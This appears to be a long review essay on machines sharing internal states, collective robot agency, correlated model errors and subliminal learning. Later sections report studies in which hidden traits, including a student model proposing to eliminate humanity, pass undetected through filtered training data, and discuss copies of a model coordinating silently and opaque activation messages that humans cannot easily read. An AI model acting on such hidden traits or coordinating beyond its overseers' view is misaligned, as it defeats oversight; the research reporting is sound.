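In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) investigated why replacing a cache fails. One copy of a model read a passage containing the answer to a question, and a second copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly by itself and 66.5% when it had the full passage.

The researchers then replaced the keys in a copy's cache with the most similar keys that the same model had produced on other texts. The replacements were close to the originals, with a similarity of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, but the copy no longer answered any questions correctly.

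They attribute this to competition between keys. The model turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 8 and 6 for two tokens give shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If slightly wrong keys change the scores to 7 and 8, the shares become 0.27 and 0.73, and the model takes most of its information from the wrong token.

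The receiver did much better when it kept its own cache and could also look things up in the sender's. After the researchers trained a small adapter for these lookups, the receiver was as accurate as if it had read the full passage itself. Replacing the receiver's activations with the sender's worked better than adding the two together, as Ramesh and Li had also found. But Deng and colleagues had to specify the right layer and the exact place in the text, which two machines would have to find on their own in practice.

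All their attempts to send activations or caches between models from different families failed. Ramesh and Li had reported good results across families, but both models in their tests had read the question, so success didn't depend on a fact that only the sender had. Fu and colleagues transferred caches between families by training a separate fuser for each sender-receiver pair, so ten models that could all send to one another would need 90 fusers. Deng and colleagues built a single adapter meant to serve any sender. It worked with senders it hadn't been trained on, provided their internal numbers were close to the receiver's.

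Copies of a model don't need a translator to share their caches. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), agents with the same weights renumber the token positions so that the two texts form one sequence, then join their caches end to end.

A fuser that matches caches token by token requires both models to read the same text, so it is of little use to machines that have seen different things. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) instead condensed the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary. For each question, they divided ten paragraphs between two copies of a model, giving each copy one of the two needed for the answer. With the summary, the receiver gave exactly the right answer to 25.3% of 5,899 questions and took 94 milliseconds per question. With a text message of up to 200 tokens, it gave exactly the right answer to 20.5% and took 502 milliseconds.

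A single copy with all ten paragraphs scored only 16.8%. The sender can't have supplied more than its five paragraphs, so part of the advantage probably comes from training. Rossi and colleagues had trained the summary on questions from the same collection, while the copies that used text had not been trained this way. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) also reports that, in one setting, its cache translator beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and models.

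Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which exchanging internal states worked as well as exchanging text but never better. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), which proposes its own translator, notes that groups of models in use still coordinate entirely in text.

Caches are also large. The model that Deng and colleagues used has 28 layers, and each layer stores 256 numbers for a token's key and 256 for its value. That makes 14,336 numbers per token, so the cache for a 256-token text takes up about 7.3 megabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can send this in 6 milliseconds, but a 1-megabit-per-second radio link takes about a minute. Two robots with a slow connection would therefore do better to send text or a short summary of the cache.

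### Vehicles that combine what they see

A car using only its own cameras and laser scanner can't detect a cyclist behind a parked van, but a car coming the other way may have a clear view. The second car could send its raw sensor data or a list of the objects it has detected. Engineers have also studied an option in between, called intermediate fusion, in which cars exchange activations from partway through their neural networks. The receiving car shifts and rotates the activations to fit its own position, combines them with its own for the same patches of road, and completes the detection.

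Combining activations can reveal objects that neither car would have listed. Suppose a network detects a cyclist when the evidence for one patch adds up to at least 1. If each car sees a different half of the cyclist and gets 0.6, neither car lists the cyclist. Their combined evidence is 1.2, so the receiving car detects the cyclist. Real networks learn how to combine the activations instead of simply adding them. Combining activations helps much less when one of the cars already has a clear view.

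Sharing a computation while it runs can require a lot of bandwidth. Suppose a car divides a square of road 80 metres wide into patches of 40 by 40 centimetres and describes each patch with 64 numbers of 16 bits. The 40,000 patches come to about 41 megabits. Sending them ten times a second takes 410 megabits a second, while direct radio links between cars typically carry a few megabits or a few tens of megabits a second. If the car sends only the 2% of patches that contain something of interest, it needs about 8 megabits a second. Sending a list of 50 objects with ten numbers each would take only 0.08 megabits a second.

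Delay matters much more here than for learned content. An adapter that arrives a second late is just as useful. But a car at 72 kilometres an hour moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so activations that old place it five patches from where it is now. The receiving network may then detect the same car twice, or find too little evidence in either place to detect it at all. If the messages include timestamps, the receiver can estimate each object's speed and update its position. An error in the sender's direction misplaces objects in a similar way. If its compass is off by one degree, an object 40 metres away from it appears 70 centimetres out of place.

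### When one member drops out

Losing a member can do more harm to the Kilobots than to the language models or cars, because no Kilobot has a complete network. If a robot fails during training, its neighbours stop once they are 100 steps ahead of it, and then the robots beyond them do the same. The whole swarm could stop unless the program removes the failed robot from its neighbours' lists. If a robot fails after training, the network loses one light reading and one slice of neurons, which may matter little in a swarm of 300.

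The effect of losing a robot also depends on how the designer divides the network among the robots. *Computing with Modular Robots* (2022) describes a simpler arrangement in which two robots serve as inputs, three as hidden neurons and one as the output. This network can't produce an answer without the output robot.

A language model that gets no message can still answer from its own text. Its average would drop from 48% to 37% in the cache experiment by Fu and colleagues. In the countries game, the smaller Llama model would drop from 78% to 0, because only the sender had Alice's location. Once its message has arrived, the sender can shut down without affecting the answer.

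A car that uses another car's activations needs new ones several times a second. If the other car turns off the road or loses its connection, the receiving car still has its own sensors, but a cyclist it detected only with the other car's help may vanish from its results a tenth of a second later. The receiving car can reduce this danger by remembering recent objects for a few seconds. Its network also has to train on cases in which no other car is sending, or it may come to depend on that help.

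### Reading what passes between the machines

A person can read the text that two models exchange, even if it doesn't reveal everything that influenced them. Activations and caches are long lists of numbers. A number from a Kilobot has meaning only in combination with the weights in the robots around it, and *Computing with Modular Robots* notes that spreading a network over several robots makes their strategy hard to reverse engineer. Fu and colleagues mention privacy as a possible benefit, since models can exchange caches without showing any text.

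That protection is limited, because an outsider with the right network can often extract the content. A language model continues a text from its cache alone, so someone with a full cache and a copy of the model that made it could instruct the copy to repeat the text. Similarly, an engineer could run a car's activations through the remaining layers of that car's network and see which objects it detects.

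Ramesh and Li suggest translating activations according to the beliefs they produce in a receiving model. An inspector might put the sender's activations into a copy of the receiver, ask which country Alice is in, and get the answer "Greece". This method reveals only what the inspector thinks to ask about, and Ramesh and Li leave it to future research.

*Draft-KV* (2026) attempts to decode its messages, which are the caches a sender builds up while trying to answer a question. The system first learns to reconstruct text from these messages and then learns to use them for a task. This is meant to make the messages useful to the receiver, but the recovered text could also help people check them.

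*Draft-KV* also distinguishes the information in a message from the information the receiver uses. A decoder might recover the word "Athens" from a message that had no effect on the receiver's answer. High scores don't prove that the message mattered either, according to an audit by Zhang and Emu (2026) that Deng and colleagues cite. So Deng and colleagues also gave the receiver internal numbers from the wrong passage. If a receiver does equally well with the wrong message, its success can't be due to what the right one contained.

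## When many machines count as one unit

Otte called his swarm of Kilobots an "artificial group mind", and people often speak of a fleet of vehicles as one thing that learns. These phrases may only be figures of speech, like calling a choir one voice. They are true descriptions if treating the machines as one unit gives better answers to practical questions than treating them separately. For example, an operator may need to know how many machines have a fault, which one to instruct, or what they will do next.

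### Five tests of unity

Two warehouse robots, A and B, have the same weights if an engineer who compares the files finds no difference. Any fault in how A's network responds is then also a fault in B's.

The robots share a memory if telling one of them something informs them all. For example, when a worker tells A that aisle 4 is closed, B avoids aisle 4 too. Having the same weights doesn't ensure this, because A stores the news in its cache or its notes, not in its weights.

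Two machines have one point of control if a command given in one place can redirect both. They have common aims if each will accept a worse result for itself when that improves the joint result. Two robots that each try to maximize their own parcel deliveries have similar aims, but they will block each other at a narrow door. If both try to raise their combined total instead, one will wait for the other to pass.

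The remaining test is whether an observer can predict the robots better by looking at both together than by looking at each alone. Suppose robots A and B each have a light that is on or off, and at every step each robot copies the other's light. An observer who knows only whether A's light is on now can't tell whether it will be on at the next step, but can predict both lights after learning the current state of B's. If each robot instead keeps its own light as it is, knowing the other's light doesn't improve the prediction.

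### Robots that merge under one controller

*Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) describes existing robots that lock together and are then controlled by one unit. Each unit is round, 17 centimetres across, and has wheels and tracks, a camera, 12 coloured lights and a three-fingered gripper that fits into a neighbour's docking ring. Joined units form a tree, and the unit at the root, called the brain unit, makes the decisions. Neighbouring units exchange messages over wifi.

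A unit on its own is its own brain. Every unit stores a description of itself and of all the units below it in the tree, including their hardware, the angles at which they are attached and any broken parts. When one robot grips another, they merge in three steps:

1. The brain unit of the attaching robot gives up control and sends its description to the unit it has gripped.
2. That unit adds its own details and passes the description up the tree.
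3. The description reaches the other robot's brain unit, which now controls the whole body.

Splitting is even simpler, because the top unit of the part that breaks away already has a description of everything below it and can take over as the brain.

The researchers demonstrated this with ten units and a green light. Separate robots near the light each pointed at it by turning on their three nearest lights, and backed away if it came too close. After all ten had merged, only the three lights nearest to the green one on the whole body came on, and all ten units drove their wheels together to move the body away. A unit at the far end could therefore retreat from a light outside its own sensor range.

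Merging makes the robot slower to react. A report has to travel up to the brain unit and a command has to travel back, so the longest delay is

2 × (steps from the brain unit to the farthest unit) × 0.1 seconds

A command takes up to 0.4 seconds to reach every unit in a four-unit body whose longest path is two steps, 0.6 seconds in a six-unit body with a three-step path, and one second in the ten-unit body, where the path is five steps. The units wait until a command has had time to reach all of them before acting on it, so that they move together.

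Mathews and colleagues estimate that, in the most compact shape, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. That would give about 10 steps, or 2 seconds, for 1,000 units. But a flat hexagonal pattern has room for only 1 + 3r(r + 1) units within r steps of the centre, so 1,000 units need 18 steps, or 3.6 seconds.

To detect failures, the brain unit regularly sends a signal called a heartbeat, which every unit acknowledges and passes on. A unit that stops receiving the heartbeat registers a failure in the unit above it, and a missing acknowledgement indicates a failure below. In one demonstration, eight units formed a Y and the researchers disabled the brain unit. Its three neighbours detached, each became the brain of a separate robot, and the three robots then merged again under a single brain. When a unit elsewhere in the body failed, the robot dropped the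 part containing it and recruited two new units.

These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the repairs would succeed. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, so the robots had learned nothing. Still, while joined, they behaved more like one machine than any fleet with identical weights.

### Robots that join without touching

Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, removed the physical link. Their swarm consists of drones and small ground robots. Two robots may communicate only when one is in the other's field of view. All run the same program, and each starts as the brain of a group of one. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other, and they merge under one brain. The brain has a map of the formation it needs, and gives each robot directly below it in the hierarchy the part of the map that robot must fill.

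Up to 12 real robots completed missions in this way. In one mission, the group came to a wall with two openings. The robots that detected an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. In another, the group split in two so that one half could look for a missing robot, and merged again when that half returned with it. The brain does not control every movement, and a ground robot may briefly depart from its orders to get around an obstacle.

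If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same formation and goals. In simulations with 65 robots, the researchers gave each robot, including the brain, a two-thirds chance of failing, and the remaining robots regrouped in all 50 trials. The group lost at most three robots when all communication failed for 30 seconds. Robot failures did more harm among the real robots, where losing one drone could cut off the ground robots below it. Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always formed within the time allowed, but about 5% of trials failed with 125 to 220 robots and about 20% with 220 to 250.

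The twelve robots had the same program before they met and after they merged, but they went from twelve units to one by the test of control. The program therefore can't have made them one unit. The group also doesn't need a particular leader to remain the same unit over time, since it carries on with the same mission under a different one.

### Groups with beliefs and aims

Companies and courts pursue aims without anything like a brain unit. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some of these groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on the second in light of the first. A shop chain seems to meet all three if its records show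 falling sales, its board has set a profit target, and it then cuts its prices.

List argues that such agency is real, and not a manner of speaking, because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing aims to them. If an explanation requires a property, he reasons, we have a provisional reason to believe in that property, as we do with gravity. He deliberately excludes many groups. Pedestrians in a street don't count, because attributing an aim to them explains nothing. Workers on strike don't count either, because their joint action is still something that individuals do together. Members of a group agent can disagree with one another, provided that the group's aims still explain what it does.

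The argument depends on the word "can't". An engineer with the programs of all ten merged robots could work out every wheel movement without mentioning an aim, though saying "it is backing away from the light" is much quicker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would accept the quicker explanation, because he counts as an agent anything we can usefully and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and aims to it. List is stricter and treats successful prediction only as evidence that his three conditions hold. Others question whether groups can be agents at all. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

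List's main concern in the 2021 article is with single AI systems, which he compares with companies as agents that are not human. He even suggests that a company is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of chips. But he notes a difference: a company's attitudes depend entirely on those of its members, while an AI system's designers merely influence it. A team of robots resembles the company here, because what the team "believes" depends on what its robots believe. (Whether a group agent can also deserve blame, as List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues, is a separate matter.)

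### A majority vote that contradicts itself

A group can't act sensibly on contradictory beliefs, but combining the beliefs of sensible members may produce them. Suppose three rescue robots vote on whether a corridor is clear, whether its floor will hold, and whether both are true, in which case the team should go in.

| | p: clear | q: floor will hold | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
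| Robot 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Robot 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each robot's beliefs are consistent, but the team believes that the corridor is clear, that the floor will hold, and that these are not both true. If each robot were equally likely to answer yes or no on each of the first two claims, independently of the others, this would happen in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9% of the time.

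One fix is to have the robots vote only on p and q, separately, and derive the answer on "p and q" by logic. The team then goes in, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Alternatively, the robots can vote only on "p and q". The team then stays out, but it can't give a reason because it has no view on the corridor or the floor.

Voting on the premises wastes fewer good opportunities than voting on the conclusion, but it causes more accidents. Suppose each robot judges each question correctly 80% of the time, independently. If the corridor is clear and the floor is sound, the team goes in 80% of the time when it votes on the premises and 70% when it votes on the conclusion. If the corridor is clear but the floor will collapse, the team goes in 9.3% of the time when it votes on the premises and 6.9% when it votes on the conclusion.

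With a third premise, the team can hold a belief that none of its members hold. If Robot 1 rejects only p, Robot 2 only q and Robot 3 only r, the team accepts each premise by two votes to one and concludes that all three are true, although every robot believes that one premise is false. List cites formal results of this kind as support for the view that a group's attitude on a given question is not simply its members' attitudes on that question.

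The merged robots avoid the problem because the brain unit alone holds the beliefs on which the body acts. They are therefore consistent, but it is less obvious that the group is the agent. We could say that one robot is the agent and uses the other nine as limbs. Giving three robots the same weights doesn't solve the problem either. If they see the same thing, they vote identically and voting is pointless. If they see different things, they can vote as in the table above.

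### Counting the copies of a model

With AI models, even what counts as a member is unclear. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares them to Pando, a grove in Utah of some 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. One tree can be cut down without the others falling, but by some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit writes that an AI individual might be one conversation, all conversations with the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and manner through successive updates. It might also be a character, though one set of weights can produce several characters, and with enough training data a different model could probably take on the same character.

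*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, discusses two further ways of counting, both based on regions of a model's activations that correspond to personas. On the instance-persona view, an individual is a stretch of one conversation during which the model stays in one persona. On the model-persona view, an individual is everything one model does in a persona, across all conversations. Suppose a company runs a single model in 1,000 conversations, all of which start in the same polite persona. In ten of them, the user gets the model to play the same villain until the end, and the rest stay polite. There are then 1,010 individuals on the instance-persona view and two on the model-persona view.

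| What counts as one individual | Number of individuals |
|---|---|
| The weights | 1 |
| A conversation | 1,000 |
| A stretch of conversation in one persona | 1,010 |
| A persona of one model, in all its conversations | 2 |

On this account, if the company replaces the model halfway through a conversation, the instance the user was talking to ends, even though the user may notice nothing. *This Is So Claude!* objects that finding an internal pattern that controls, say, a model's tendency to flatter doesn't establish where one AI mind stops and another begins. Ordinary people also recognise a character without knowing anything about activations. The paper mentions a very different account, on which AI systems of the same kind are identical if people can trust them to the same degree in the same contexts, whatever they are physically made of.

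Counting by weights can also split what looks like one agent into several. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an apparently single AI agent is often a group of running copies of several models.

The correct count depends on the purpose. An engineer repairing a dangerous response deals with one thing, the weights. A customer who has told a chatbot about an allergy deals with one conversation, because the other 999 don't contain that fact unless the company gives them all access to common notes. The first case corresponds to the test of same weights, and the second to the test of shared memory.

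Kulveit warns that people may expect a model to have the stable aims of a person when its behaviour changes with the context. They may also overlook that separate copies can coordinate without exchanging a message, because each can predict that the others will do as it does. This coordination matters for plans to make AI systems safe by setting them against each other. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard to produce, because you know too much about what each hand will do. The comparison is an intuition, and only experiments can establish whether two copies of a model behave like two hands.

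### The equation for a collective agent

In *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents*, Thomas, Hashash and Saad (2026) claim to have derived the unity of a group mathematically. They propose giving every robot, drone or vehicle a digital twin, a program that models the machine and its surroundings. Each twin would run partly on its machine and partly on nearby network computers, and the twins would exchange conclusions by radio, for example that a corridor is likely to collapse. They say the resulting network "is itself a cognitive agent", rather than only a means of coordinating agents.

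The argument uses active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce free energy, roughly the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses. Such an agent needs a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates inside from outside. Once the values of these variables are known, the outside provides no further information about the inside. A robot's blanket might consist of its sensor readings and motor commands. For a group, the sensors and motors that face the outside world form a joint blanket, and the radio messages between members lie within it.

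Thomas and colleagues then state that the group's internal states and actions, α, obey the same equation as those of a single agent:

rate of change of α ∝ slope of log p

Here p is the long-run probability of each joint state of the group, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The group tends to move towards its most probable states. The equation holds provided that each machine computes much faster than the machines exchange messages, and that p exists, which means the group has settled enough that these probabilities no longer change.

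The paper takes the equation from *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026), which also states the equation's conditions without deriving them. The mathematics therefore shows that a group is an agent in this sense if it meets the conditions, but not that any group of machines does. Thomas and colleagues report no experiment.

The paper's condition on speed is plausible, since on-board computation takes milliseconds and radio coordination takes tens of milliseconds. The steady state is more doubtful because robots join and leave, batteries run down and missions end. The group's collective intelligence is also meant to grow throughout a mission, which is hard to reconcile with fixed probabilities unless the growth is very slow. By the paper's own account, the single-agent description makes sense only if the machines commit to their actions within a synchronised window of time,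 which no existing wireless standard guarantees.

Even a group that met the conditions would have passed only a weak test, because a cup of coffee cools according to an equation of the same form. Let x be the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's. In the long run x stays close to 0, with tiny random fluctuations, so log p falls in proportion to x² as x moves away from 0, and its slope is proportional to −x. The coffee therefore cools fastest when it is hottest. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) says that any system with a Markov blanket can be shown to engage in active inference. The boundary is also partly the researcher's choice. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) says that researchers have to design the blanket and that the appropriate one depends on the goal.

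The same paper by Thomas and colleagues contains a more useful measure, Φ (phi), which quantifies the test of prediction. Φ is the information that the whole group's present state gives about its next state, minus the information that the separate parts give about their own next states. If the group can be divided in several ways, Φ is the smallest of these differences. For the two robots with lights, where each light is equally likely to be on or off, the results are as follows.

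| Behaviour of the lights | Information from the pair | Information from A and B separately | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot copies the other's light | 2 bits | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Each robot keeps its own light | 2 bits | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Both lights are always the same and never change | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 |

The last row resembles two copies of a model in identical situations. The copies match perfectly, but they score lowest because watching the second one adds no information. A high score doesn't make a group an agent, since two lights that swap states score high but have no aims. The measure is also impractical for large groups, as Thomas and colleagues admit. Even ten machines can be divided into two or more parts in 115,974 ways.

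### Three groups compared

The table applies the five tests to a fleet of vehicles, the merged robots and Otte's Kilobots. The vehicles in this example run the same driving network, get regular updates from their manufacturer and otherwise drive independently.

| Test | Vehicle fleet | Merged robots | Otte's swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes, once all have installed the update | No learned weights; rules written by hand | No; same program, but each robot has its own slice of the network |
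| Shared memory | Only through updates, after a delay | Partly; the brain unit knows the whole body, the others only what is below them | Partly; the network as a whole stores what it learned, and no robot has all of it |
| One point of control | For updates, not for driving | Yes, and replaceable | No; any robot's decision can spread to the others |
| Common aims | Similar aims, but each vehicle has its own destination | Yes, through the brain unit's commands | Yes; all help to form the same face |
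| Better predicted as a group | Hardly, from minute to minute | Yes; units react to things they can't detect | Yes; one light reading says little about which face will appear |

The fleet best meets the test of having the same weights, which is usually what people mean when they call it one thing. The Kilobots fail that test and have no leader, but the group is still the right unit to study to predict which face they will form. The merged robots have the strongest claim to being one unit, but only while they are attached.

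### The case against counting copies as one

A sceptic can grant all of this and still deny that a fleet is one unit. Two printed copies of a novel contain the same words but are still two books. The vehicles share a type, like the novel's text, but the things that drive, brake and collide are separate objects. List's account supports the sceptic. Thousands of vehicles that respond alike to a red light are no more a group agent than thousands of pedestrians who do the same. The robots of Zhu and colleagues also support the sceptic, since they ran identical programs but were separate units until they merged.

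One reply is that a fleet differs from a pile of books because its copies keep changing one another. If one vehicle meets an unfamiliar type of roadworks and the manufacturer trains on the recording, every vehicle may handle such roadworks better the following month. Over months, an observer does need to know about the whole fleet to predict what one vehicle will do. The sceptic can accept this too and say that the fleet learns as one unit but its vehicles still drive separately, since two of them may compete for the same parking space.

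Kulveit's side replies that copies may coordinate simply because they are alike. The strength of this reply depends on how they coordinate. Two clocks that strike noon together have a common cause, and neither responds to the other. If a copy chooses an action because it expects the other copies to choose the same one, its behaviour depends on the group in a way a clock's does not, and the comparison with books becomes much weaker. Identical weights make this kind of coordination possible but do not show that it happens.

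Even if the sceptic is right, counting the machines as one still has a practical use. Separate driving systems with the same weights can't be relied on to check each other, and a manufacturer that finds a dangerous error in one vehicle's network has to recall every vehicle with those weights.

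## How errors and hidden traits spread through shared content

Machines that run on the same weights tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have a 1% chance of failing the first time they meet a glass door. On average ten will fail, whether or not the robots have anything in common, but what they share affects how far the actual number is likely to be from ten.

Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance of failing, so that ten fail on average. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, and more than 20 robots will almost never fail. If all the robots have the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 100. An operator with 20 spare robots can cope with nearly any outcome when failures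 are independent, but when the flaw is shared, the spares are either not needed or replace only 20 of the 1,000 failed robots.

Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. Errors are correlated when machines make them together because of a shared cause. The correlation ρ is 0 for independent failures and 1 for machines that always fail together. For N machines that each fail with probability p,

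standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

In the example, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32. Such small correlations matter because 1,000 robots form almost 500,000 pairs, and each pair is slightly more likely to fail together.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Correlated error is easiest to measure in language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, both models chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time. Models that picked wrong options at random would have agreed 12.7% of the time. On a second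 leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with a third by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

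Shared errors make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

Random choice is a lenient baseline, however, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others and a few questions may have the wrong answer in the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same option. Tieman and Markou therefore used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide in general.

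Some excess agreement remained. On a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 the maximum, it was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity here means how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' texts together. Similarity in meaning alone did not predict which models would fail together.

Even this baseline depends on the choice of models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that comparing only closely related models can't distinguish a shared mistake from a hard question. Correlated errors are therefore hardest to detect in groups of closely related models, which have the most of them.

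### How many opinions a group is worth

People often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, which works well if the models' errors are independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

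Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 when a few enormous quantities had less weight. Averaging 15 independent errors would make the typical error about 3.9 times smaller, but averaging across these models did not reduce their systematic error. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, too few to explain the result.

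Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, convert the correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The experiments mostly used small models and questions with two possible answers. Copies of one model can answer differently because a language model's word choice is partly random, but their errors still had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

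The correlation rose when developers trained a model to give the kind of answer people prefer, a standard late stage of training. For a model with 70 billion weights, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, making the model more uniform, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. Begin and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, which may have raised all these correlations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models that forecast real events, and counts three such models as about 1.3 independent ones. The formula above gives 1.2. Pooled human forecasts had about half the mean squared error of the best model.

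### A trait that passes through numbers

Training on similar text may be enough to explain why these models made the same mistakes, even if they exchanged nothing. But models also train on one another's output, and this can pass on traits that nobody can find in the text.

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic experiment:

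1. An instruction tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a news report on the version that Nature published in April 2026, gives the result for a teacher model that preferred owls. Its student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on numbers from a neutral model. Training on numbers therefore does not by itself produce the preference.

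*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) summarises further controls that Cloud and colleagues ran. Other language models detected no trace of the trait in the lists. Giving a model the lists to read, without training it on them, did not reveal the trait either. Shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that it depended on the order of the numbers as well as on which ones the teacher favoured. Students built on a different model from the teacher's mostly did not acquire the trait.

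Harmful traits spread in the same way. According to Live Science, one student model's answer to a question about ruling the world was to eliminate humanity.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher whatever data it trains on. In the two-weight edge detector, for example, teacher and student both start at (0.2, 0.2). The teacher then learns to respond more strongly to a bright left side, which changes its weights to (0.6, 0.2).

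The student trains only on a uniformly bright picture. The teacher's output for this picture is 0.8 and the student's is 0.4, which is 0.4 too low. By the same learning rule as before, each of the student's weights rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, to (0.4, 0.4). Its output for a bright left side has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, closer to the teacher's 0.6, although it has never processed such a picture. The right weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the two networks' weights are closer overall.

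A student whose weights start at (0.2, 0.8) also outputs 0.2 for a bright left side. Its output for the uniform picture is 1.0, which is 0.2 too high, so training lowers both weights by 0.1. Its output for a bright left side then drops to 0.1, further from the teacher's.

The general argument uses two lists of numbers. Let d be the teacher's small change to each weight, and let g say how steeply the output for one training example rises with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The student's update is

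update = step size × (g · d) × g

Multiplying this update by d in the same way shows whether it points in the teacher's direction. The result is step size × (g · d)², which can't be negative. This holds for any example, so filtering the data doesn't stop the movement. The argument requires small changes and a shared start, because otherwise the difference in outputs doesn't come from d alone. It also doesn't show how much of the trait the student will acquire.

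In the owl experiment, only an instruction made the teacher love owls, and its weights had not changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction works much like adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's output changed the student's weights so that they produced a similar addition, which made the teacher's temporary change lasting in the student. When the researchers removed the addition from the teacher while it was writing, students hardly acquired the trait.

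Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the trait travels through meaningful associations, such as cats and their nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, although noise should have weakened it if meaning carried the trait. The teacher and student apparently shared accidental links between animals and numbers, and the noise added more of them.

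### How robust the effect is

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of training with small adapters. In their tests, it was strongest at a certain adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student of a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves 50.4% of the time when the question followed the same standard instruction as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

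In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, sizes or architectures, though it was usually far weaker. The table gives their results for number lists and models with 160 million weights. The middle column shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much those students gained over their own controls.

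| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain of those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
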